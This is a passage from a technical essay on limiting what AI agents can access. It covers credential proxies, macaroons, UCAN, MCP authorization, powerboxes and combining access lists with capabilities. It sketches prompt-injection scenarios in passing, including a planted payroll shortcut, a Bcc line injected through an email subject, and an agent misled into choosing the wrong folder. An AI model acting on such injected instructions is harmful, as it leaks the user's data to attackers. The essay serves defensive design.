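4. When the model calls `read(3)`, the proxy looks up the third file, attaches Dana's token and downloads the file. It returns only the text, because the service's full reply might include a download link that works without the token.
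5. When the model calls `send`, the proxy fills in the accountant's address.
6. At the end of the run, the proxy discards both objects.

Even short wrappers like these can have vulnerabilities. If suppliers can upload files to the folder, one of them might upload a shortcut to the payroll. A proxy that followed shortcuts would open the payroll with Dana's login, so the code lists only ordinary files. The code also checks for line breaks because many mail systems put the subject and the recipients on separate lines at the top of a message. If the model wrote a subject containing a line break followed by `Bcc:` and an attacker's address, a wrapper without this check could send the attacker a copy.

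### What the proxy costs

The proxy reduces the agent's authority by holding the users' tokens itself, so anyone who breaks into a proxy that serves 200 employees gets all 200 people's tokens. Narrow scopes reduce the damage a little. If the tokens only allowed reading files and sending mail, the attacker couldn't delete files or read anyone's inbox, but could still read every file and send mail to anyone.

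Somebody also has to keep the wrappers correct as the services change. If the mail provider adds a new way to copy in other people, a wrapper that forwards fields it doesn't recognise will let the model use that feature. Building each request from scratch is safer. AC4A relies on each application to work out which resources a call affects, but Dana's mail provider doesn't do this, so whoever writes the proxy must.

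The protocols that connect agents to tools change too. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), say in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

The provider's logs show only Dana's account, so the proxy has to keep its own log of each run's requests. Deville imagines a company with 100 employees who each use three assistants, with each assistant starting ten times a day per employee. That makes 3,000 agent instances a day, and the services can't distinguish between one person's agents. Revoking a token to stop one agent may stop others that share it. A proxy can at least discard one run's references without affecting other runs.

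Karp thinks wrappers can always be made to work, but worries about their speed, their resource use, and what happens when they fail. Agents also make up their plans as they go, so nobody can write every wrapper in advance. Karp suggests that an agent might be able to write the wrappers it needs. This would be fairly safe if the agent only narrowed references it already held, for instance to give a helper access to a single invoice, because the wrapper couldn't reach anything the agent couldn't. But letting the model write the code that holds Dana's login would not be safe.

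### Links and tokens in use today

An intermediary that acts as a proxy has to relay every request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes two alternatives. The intermediary can ask the service to issue a narrower credential, or it can derive one from its own credential without contacting the service. Several existing kinds of link and token allow one or the other.

**Share links.** Dana could create a view-only link to the invoice folder and give it to the harness, which would need no login to the storage service. An unguessable link like this both names the folder and grants access to it. But as Deville notes, Dana can't control who gets the link next. To share just one invoice, Dana would have to ask the service for another link. Disabling a link cuts off everyone who uses it.

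Amazon's S3 and similar storage services accept pre-signed URLs, which are links that each allow one operation on one file until a set time. A program with an S3 access key can make such a link without contacting Amazon, by signing the file's name, the operation and the expiry time. The recipient can't change any of these without invalidating the signature. Dana's proxy could give a download tool a five-minute link to the March invoice, but anyone who copied the link could use it repeatedly until it expired.

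An ordinary OAuth access token works for whoever holds it, so it is partly like a capability. But it usually identifies only a service and some kinds of action, and the request then names the particular file. To get a narrower token, the holder has to request one from the issuing server and can get only what that server offers. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a program ask for permission as specific as one payment to one account, if the service supports it.

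**Macaroons.** A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without being able to remove the existing ones. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone who has the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the storage service accepts macaroons and has a secret key `K`. The chain for Dana's agent could look like this:

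```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "dana-81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = invoices")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 15:00")
```

1. The service computes `s0` and gives the proxy the identifier `dana-81` together with `s0`. This token gives access to all of Dana's files.
2. The proxy adds three caveats. For each one, it uses the previous code as the key to compute the next. It doesn't need to contact the service.
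3. The proxy gives the harness the identifier, the caveats and `s3`, but none of the earlier codes.
4. When the harness makes a request, the service starts from `K` and computes the chain again. If it also gets `s3`, nobody has altered the caveats. The service then checks that the request satisfies all of them.

To remove the time limit, the harness would need `s2`, which it can't work out from `s3`. Adding "folder = payroll" wouldn't give it access to that folder, because a request would have to satisfy both folder caveats. The harness could add "file = march.txt" before passing the token to a helper, which could then read only that invoice.

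A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation.

This works only if the service can check the caveats. The mail provider could enforce "recipient = the accountant" only if its developers had written code to check recipients. With macaroons, a provider doesn't have to issue every narrow token, but it still has to work out what each request affects. Ping Identity's *Macaroons* describes a product that issues OAuth tokens in this format, so a client can derive many narrow tokens from a broad one. Madden (2024) lists the standard OAuth fields that can serve as caveats, including the scope, the intended service and the expiry time. None of these fields identifies a folder, so the service would need a separate scope for the invoices.

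**UCAN.** A UCAN is a delegation signed with a public-key signature, so anyone can check it, whereas only a service that has `K` can check a macaroon. A UCAN names the recipient's public key, the resource, the permitted action and any further limits, such as the addresses a message may go to. The recipient can sign a narrower delegation for a helper without contacting the service, which later checks the whole chain of delegations. As with other certificates issued to a key, a copy is useless without the recipient's secret key, but the recipient can delegate to any public key.

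| Form | Does it name the resource? | Can a holder narrow it offline? | Can it be confined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share link | Yes | No | No |
| Pre-signed URL | Yes, with one operation | No, only the owner of the signing key can make a narrower one | No, but it expires |
| OAuth access token | Usually just the service | No | No, unless it is tied to a key |
| Macaroon | If a caveat does | Yes | Partly, if a caveat ties it to a machine or a login |
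| UCAN | Yes | Yes | Partly: copies don't work without the key, but the holder can delegate to anyone |

All five are text, so the harness should keep them out of the model's input.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version current since July, authorization is optional. Servers that run locally should take their credentials from the environment, and remote servers that use authorization should follow OAuth:

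1. The client asks for a token and must include a `resource` parameter, which identifies the server, not a particular file.
2. The client sends the token with every request, as a bearer token.
3. The server must check that the token was issued for that server.
4. If the token lacks a scope such as `files:write`, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then ask for a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before.

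This means that an agent's rights tend to grow during a task. If an agent with read access has to write one file, its next token allows both reading and writing. If the server doesn't say at the start which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't judge individual scopes, but it also warns that a stolen token does more damage if it is broad. It advises servers to publish a minimal list and add scopes only when an operation needs them.

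The rules suit Dana's proxy fairly well. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a tool server must not pass a client's token on to another service and must use a separate token there. A tool server can therefore hold Dana's login while the agent's token works only at the tool server. A server's address may also include a path, so a developer could give the folder reader and the mailer different addresses, and a token for the folder reader would then fail at the mailer. The protocol allows this design but doesn't require it.

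MCP also uses handles that look like capabilities but aren't. The July version removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between requests, such as a shopping basket, gives the model a handle to pass back. Servers must not accept the handle as proof of identity, and the guidance recommends tying each handle to a user. This is sensible because a model can copy the handle anywhere, but it doesn't separate two agents that work for the same person. If Dana's invoice agent leaked a handle, Dana's payroll agent could use it unless the server also tied it to a particular run.

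*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) acknowledges that MCP authorization still assumes that a person approves access in a browser. Planned changes include tokens tied to a key, and a standard way for agents to identify themselves and delegate narrower authority to helpers.

### Granting access by choosing

People should be able to share a file without writing a caveat. A powerbox lets them grant access to a file by choosing it, for example in a file dialog that gives Word an open document instead of a path. Apple's macOS has done this for sandboxed applications since 2011. Google Drive does something similar on the web, where an application with the `drive.file` scope can open only files that it created or that the user chose for it.

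The evidence on usability is mixed. In 2012 Franziska Roesner and colleagues built a prototype that granted access through ordinary actions, such as pressing a camera button, and their surveys suggested that this matched what many users already expected. In 2006 Alexander DeWitt and Jasna Kuljis tested an early version of Polaris, which confined Windows programs and used the file dialog as a powerbox. Participants had trouble with security decisions and knowingly gave up protection to finish their work faster.

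Karp describes another problem, from an editor by Marc Stiegler. Clicking "Share" gave the recipient whatever access the user had open at the time, so someone who was editing a document shared permission to edit it. People did this by accident, so the designers added a menu of options, which meant an extra click for every share.

A powerbox works because the choice shows what the user wants, and this no longer holds when an agent makes the choice. If a prompt injection tells the agent to pick the contracts folder, the choice shows what the attacker wants. An agent that controls the user's whole desktop could also click through the file dialog, so the dialog has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on the user's phone.

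The agent can still propose a file for the user to confirm, but frequent prompts lead people to approve without looking. It is better to use choices the user makes anyway, as when Dana drags the invoice folder into the chat and picks the accountant from a contact list.

Dana can't choose things that don't exist yet. Deville gives the example of a travel agent that books a rental car to match a flight, then has to cancel the car because the flight is no longer available. Permission to cancel any booking would be too broad, and nobody could have named this booking in advance. Deville's solution is that when the agent books the car, the rental company issues a credential for cancelling only that booking. This resembles the rule in object-capability systems that whoever creates an object receives a reference to it, but it needs the rental company's cooperation.

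### Administrators, leavers and developers

Large organisations generally want administrators to decide what software can access. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension that lets them do this through their existing staff login system. Employees sign in once and get access to all the servers the company has approved for them, which avoids the repeated consent prompts that had been one of users' main complaints. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting the extension. It makes access depend more on identity, although a company could still put a proxy with narrow references behind each approved server.

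Identity also makes it easier to end people's access when they leave. If Dana left a larger company, an administrator could disable one account, and the proxy's references would stop working because they depend on Dana's login. The invoice run would also stop until somebody set it up again under another account. A share link that Dana had copied to a personal phone might keep working. The link would also complicate a compliance review, since it doesn't show who has a copy.

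Developers' habits are another obstacle. Fly.io, a cloud hosting company that calls itself the internet's largest user of macaroons, lets customers narrow their own tokens, but it reported in *Operationalizing Macaroons* in March 2025 that they rarely do. In *Example of token attenuation*, a customer who wanted a token that could only list and create certificates had to ask on the company's forum what to type. *A project using Macaroons*, a mailing-list post, blames the lack of a specification for caveats other than time limits. Madden also mentions the missing standard and says that few people like the main software library.

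Fly.io's own engineers have benefited much more. They can restrict a program's token to one machine, so an intruder who takes over a physical server gets only the tokens used there. This required a separate service of about 5,000 lines of code, running on isolated hardware, to store the keys and a list of revoked tokens. Other systems cache its results, which covers over 98% of token checks, and regularly check it for new revocations. If they lose contact with it for too long, they discard their caches. The service hadn't needed emergency attention in over a year.

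The financial technology company Chain took two weeks to add macaroons and five months to remove them. *An Over-Engineering Disaster with Macaroons* (Charmes, 2018) summarises a talk about this by Tess Rinearson, Chain's vice-president of engineering. With macaroons in place, everything depended on the company's dashboard and would fail if it did. Users found the system confusing, developers found it so hard to run on their own machines that they stopped trying, and revocation could take five minutes. The server had kept no copies of the tokens, so the engineers couldn't convert them to the new system.

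To avoid a sudden switch, Semgrep proposes adding capabilities to agent protocols in three phases. Servers would first advertise the capabilities they can issue, then accept them with tool calls, and finally refuse any call that lacks one. A server could label a capability "legacy" if it wraps an old service without narrowing access. In the second phase, a call without a capability would still go through with the agent's ordinary permissions, so a misled agent could leave the capability out. The change would therefore give a company little protection until its servers, or its own harness, refused such calls.

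## Can capabilities and access control lists be combined?

A system can use both models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* recommended keeping an access control list as the lasting record of who may use what, and having the system make capabilities from that list for the actual work. Programs would copy capabilities freely only in the lowest layer of the system, where they don't last long.

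They reasoned that anyone who copies a capability is in effect making a decision about access, which the owner often can't reverse. An ACL postpones that decision until somebody tries to use the resource. But searching a list takes time, especially if the user belongs to several groups, whereas checking a capability takes only a single comparison.

### Checking the list once

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a machine that searches the list once and remembers the answer. Each segment of memory has an access controller, which holds the segment's ACL and its location. Programs refer to the segment by the controller's identifier, which doesn't need to be secret. Suppose a program working for Doe reads a segment a thousand times:

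1. On the first read, the processor sends the name "Doe" and the request to the memory system.
2. The memory system finds Doe on the segment's list, with permission to read.
3. The processor loads a capability for the segment into a hidden "shadow" register.
4. The other 999 reads go through the shadow register, and nothing consults the list.

The program can't see the shadow register, so it can't pass the capability to Smith. It can give Smith the controller's identifier, but the machine will then look for Smith on the list.

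However, changes to the list don't affect capabilities already in the registers. If the owner removes Doe after the tenth read, the remaining 990 reads still succeed. The system could fix this by clearing every shadow register on every processor whenever a list changes, which would force a new check at the next use. But then even a small change to one list would briefly slow down every running program.

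Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, proposed a more selective version called SCAP. Programs can store and share capabilities, but the first time a running program uses one, the system checks the resource's ACL and caches the result. If the ACL changes, the system discards only the cached results for that resource.

Karger's example is a program that calculates missile trajectories. Its author, V, wants to steal another user's data. When that user runs the program, the program hides a copy of the capability for the data in a file. V later runs the program and retrieves the capability, but can't use it because V isn't on the data's access control list. The program could still copy the data itself into a file that V can read, so Karger would add rules about where information may flow.

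SCAP checks the logged-in user's name, not the program's. Programs working for the same person can therefore share capabilities without anyone editing a list, while the list still limits whose programs can use them. Under the same check, Dana's invoice agent could give a helper access to one invoice, but a capability that leaked to another company's agent would not work there.

### Open files

Unix follows the same pattern. It checks a file's permissions when a program opens the file, then gives the program a descriptor. Lecture slides from Columbia University give efficiency as the reason. For years, the official standard for Unix-like systems let each system decide how `chmod()`, the call that changes a file's permissions, affected files that were already open. Cragun (2010), in *chmod() should have no effect on open file descriptors*, pointed out that conforming systems determine permission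 when they create the descriptor, and that the standard doesn't list a permission error for reading or writing. The standards group accepted the objection.

Files on another computer can behave differently. The Linux manual's *chmod(2)* explains that on NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, tightening permissions immediately affects files that are already open, because the server controls access while the user's own computer keeps track of which files are open.

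The designer of an agent's harness has to make a similar choice. If a run lasts ten minutes, checking the access control list only at the start may be reasonable. If a run lasts all day, the harness could let the agent keep reading through an open reference but check the list again before each email or payment, where a mistake is harder to undo.

Lopriore reverses the order, so that a capability determines which entries in an ACL the holder can use. The lists name sets of rights, called domains, instead of people. A "gate" is a password-like token for one or more domains, and its holder can make a gate for fewer of those domains without contacting the system. Dana could have one domain for reading invoices and another for updating the ledger, and give a helper a gate for the invoices only. If Dana added another folder to the invoice domain, existing gates would cover it.

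But a gate for both domains combines their rights, and the program still names the file separately. An agent with that gate could therefore be tricked into saving its summary over the ledger, as it could under an ordinary account.

### Capabilities that name their holder

A token that works for anyone who holds it is dangerous if leaked. Gong (1989), in *A secure identity-based capability system*, built the holder's identity into each capability, so the system, ICAP, could monitor and record transfers and decide whether to allow them.

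Sandhu and Suri (1993), in *A distributed capability-based architecture for the Transform model*, extended Gong's design. A server keeps a secret random number, or seed, for each document, and adds a seal to every capability it issues:

```
seal = f(holder, document, rights, seed)
```

The function `f` is public, but nobody can compute a valid seal without the seed. Suppose Joe, a scientist, owns a document and wants Sam, a security officer, to review it:

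1. Joe sends the server a signed request to let Sam review the document, together with Joe's own capability.
2. The server checks the signature, computes the seal for Joe's identity and compares it with the one on the capability.
3. The server consults its policy, which allows owners to ask security officers for a review.
4. The server makes a capability with Sam's identity in the seal, and Joe forwards it to Sam.

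If Sam sends a copy to another scientist, Jill, she can't use it. Jill has to sign her own request, so the server computes the seal with her identity and gets a different result.

If only a few capabilities for the document exist, the server cancels one by changing the seed and sending new capabilities to everyone who should keep access. If there are many, it adds the person and the cancelled rights to a revocation list, which it checks at every request. In Sandhu and Suri's example there are six capabilities, so the server replaces them if the threshold is seven and uses the list if it is four. To send replacements, the server needs a record of all the holders, which also makes access review much easier.

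Tandon, Fong and Safavi-Naini explain in *HCAP* (2018) that a central server can issue ICAP-style tokens for devices such as smart locks, and that a lock can check a token without knowing the access policy. The lock must still confirm who is presenting the token.

For agents, tying a token to an identity makes a stolen copy useless without the holder's signing key and lets the service verify which identity made each request. AGENTCAP ties its tokens to particular agents for similar reasons. The benefit depends on how narrow the identities are. If the invoice agent and the payroll agent both sign as Dana, either can use the other's tokens, and the log doesn't show which one acted.

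### The objection from capability designers

This design makes delegation harder. Joe can't give Sam access without going through the server, which must be running, recognise Sam, and have a rule that permits the transfer. An agent that starts a helper for thirty seconds would need an identity and a signing key for it, as well as a new capability for each resource.

Miller and colleagues argue that these extra checks "fix problems that do not exist", and cite both Gong's work and Karger's. Gong had reasoned that because a capability is a string of bits, it can spread without the system detecting it. Miller and colleagues reply, as they do to Boebert, that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

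In *Security in KeyKOS* (1986), Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues had made a similar case. They opposed adding a security label to each capability and checking it at every access, because this would slow the system and put policy in the wrong layer. They wrote that the important question in a capability system is which connections exist.

KeyKOS still used identity, but in programs above the kernel. A program called the receptionist authenticated users. For access review, Rajunas and colleagues planned a security administrator with a database of current and past connections, though they had only a prototype of the database. They objected to checking identity every time a program used a capability, but not to knowing who the users were.

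The objection is convincing inside one harness. If the model sees only labels from its own run's table, a copied label doesn't work elsewhere, so adding Dana's name to each reference would add little protection. The objection is much weaker for tokens that travel between companies, because those really are strings of bits. Gong, like Sandhu and Suri, was designing for networks, where no single kernel controls every machine.

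Even there, naming the holder limits who can use the token, but others can still benefit from it. Sam can read the document and send Jill the text, or make requests on her behalf, and a misled agent can do the same for an attacker.

### Do agents need an identity as well?

Deville, writing for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that object capabilities alone are not enough for agents. The foundation promotes portable digital identities, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arguments should be answered separately.

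One argument for combining capabilities with access control lists is that nobody can predict every right an agent will need. For example, an agent that books a rental car may later have to cancel it. This is true, but the credential Deville proposes for the cancellation is itself a capability. Deville would also restrict it to the agent that made the booking. This makes a stolen copy useless, but if the agent crashes, its replacement can't cancel the car unless it can take over the old agent's identity.

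Another argument is the "patchwork problem", as Dmitri Zagidulin, co-chair of the foundation's working group on agents, calls it. One source may give an agent permission to read and another may give it permission to write, and the agent may then combine them in a way that neither source intended. For example, it could read Dana's contracts and post them on a customer's forum. Giving the agent a name doesn't prevent this, because it still holds both permissions. Knowing the agent by the same name would help the two services notice the combination only if they compared records. Dana's harness is better placed to prevent it, because it can detect both references and refuse to put them in the same run.

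The argument about accountability is stronger. Andor Kesselman, another co-chair of the group, compares a shared credential to a car key passed between several people. If somebody crashes the car, the owner can't prove who was driving. Capability designers can reply that Horton records who is responsible for each delegated capability, but it does so by attaching identities. A separate forwarder for each recipient also shows which reference somebody used, but Dana needs a record of who received that reference to identify the person.

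An agent also needs some form of identity to ask for new rights. Saltzer and Schroeder thought a running program could not negotiate for more capabilities until designers restored the accountability that capability systems lose, since whoever grants a capability needs to know who is asking for it.

Karp, whom Deville interviewed, says an agent's identifier matters only because it lets others verify where the agent came from and what it can do. That is a reason to check identity when issuing a right or investigating an incident, but not a reason for a service to grant access based on the agent's name. Deville also acknowledges that registering identities affects performance, checking for revocation adds delay, and short-lived agents need keys that somebody has to manage.

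### A layered design for Dana

A harness could use identity to decide which references to issue, and then rely on the references during the run:

1. Dana keeps a list of what each kind of run may receive. Entry 17 allows an invoice run to read the invoice folder and write to the accountant.
2. When a run starts, the harness gives it an identity, such as `invoice-run-0412`, and records who started it and which software it uses.
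3. A small program, the issuer, checks the list and creates the two references. Each goes through a forwarder and expires after an hour.
4. The model chooses among the references. The run's name doesn't give it access to anything.
5. If the run starts a helper, the harness gives the helper its own identity and some of the run's references, perhaps in a weaker form. The helper doesn't need an entry on Dana's list.
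6. If Dana changes entry 17, the issuer switches off every forwarder that it created under the old entry, including any that a helper is using.

For a service at another company, the harness could use a token tied to a key that the model never sees. Every action would leave a record that connects the identity, the reference and the list:

```
10:42  run: invoice-run-0412   started by: Dana
       reference: mail-to-accountant   action: send
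       issued under: entry 17   received from: issuer
```

This design keeps several weaknesses of ACLs. If entry 17 is too broad, every invoice run gets too much access. Anyone who can edit the list or take over the issuer can give a run access to anything the harness can reach, and if the issuer fails, no new run can start. The mail service still recognises only Dana's account, so the proxy that holds the login remains a valuable target.

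Some weaknesses of capabilities remain too. A misled model can still misuse the references it holds, and switching off a forwarder doesn't take back what the model has already read.

When the models are combined, the list and the live references can also disagree, which is a problem neither model has alone. If the issuer misses one forwarder in step 6, the list will show that access has ended while the run continues to use it. An auditor therefore has to compare the list with the harness's tables. The log can show that `invoice-run-0412` sent a message, but not that a sentence in a supplier's invoice caused it, so Dana would also need to keep a copy of what the model read.
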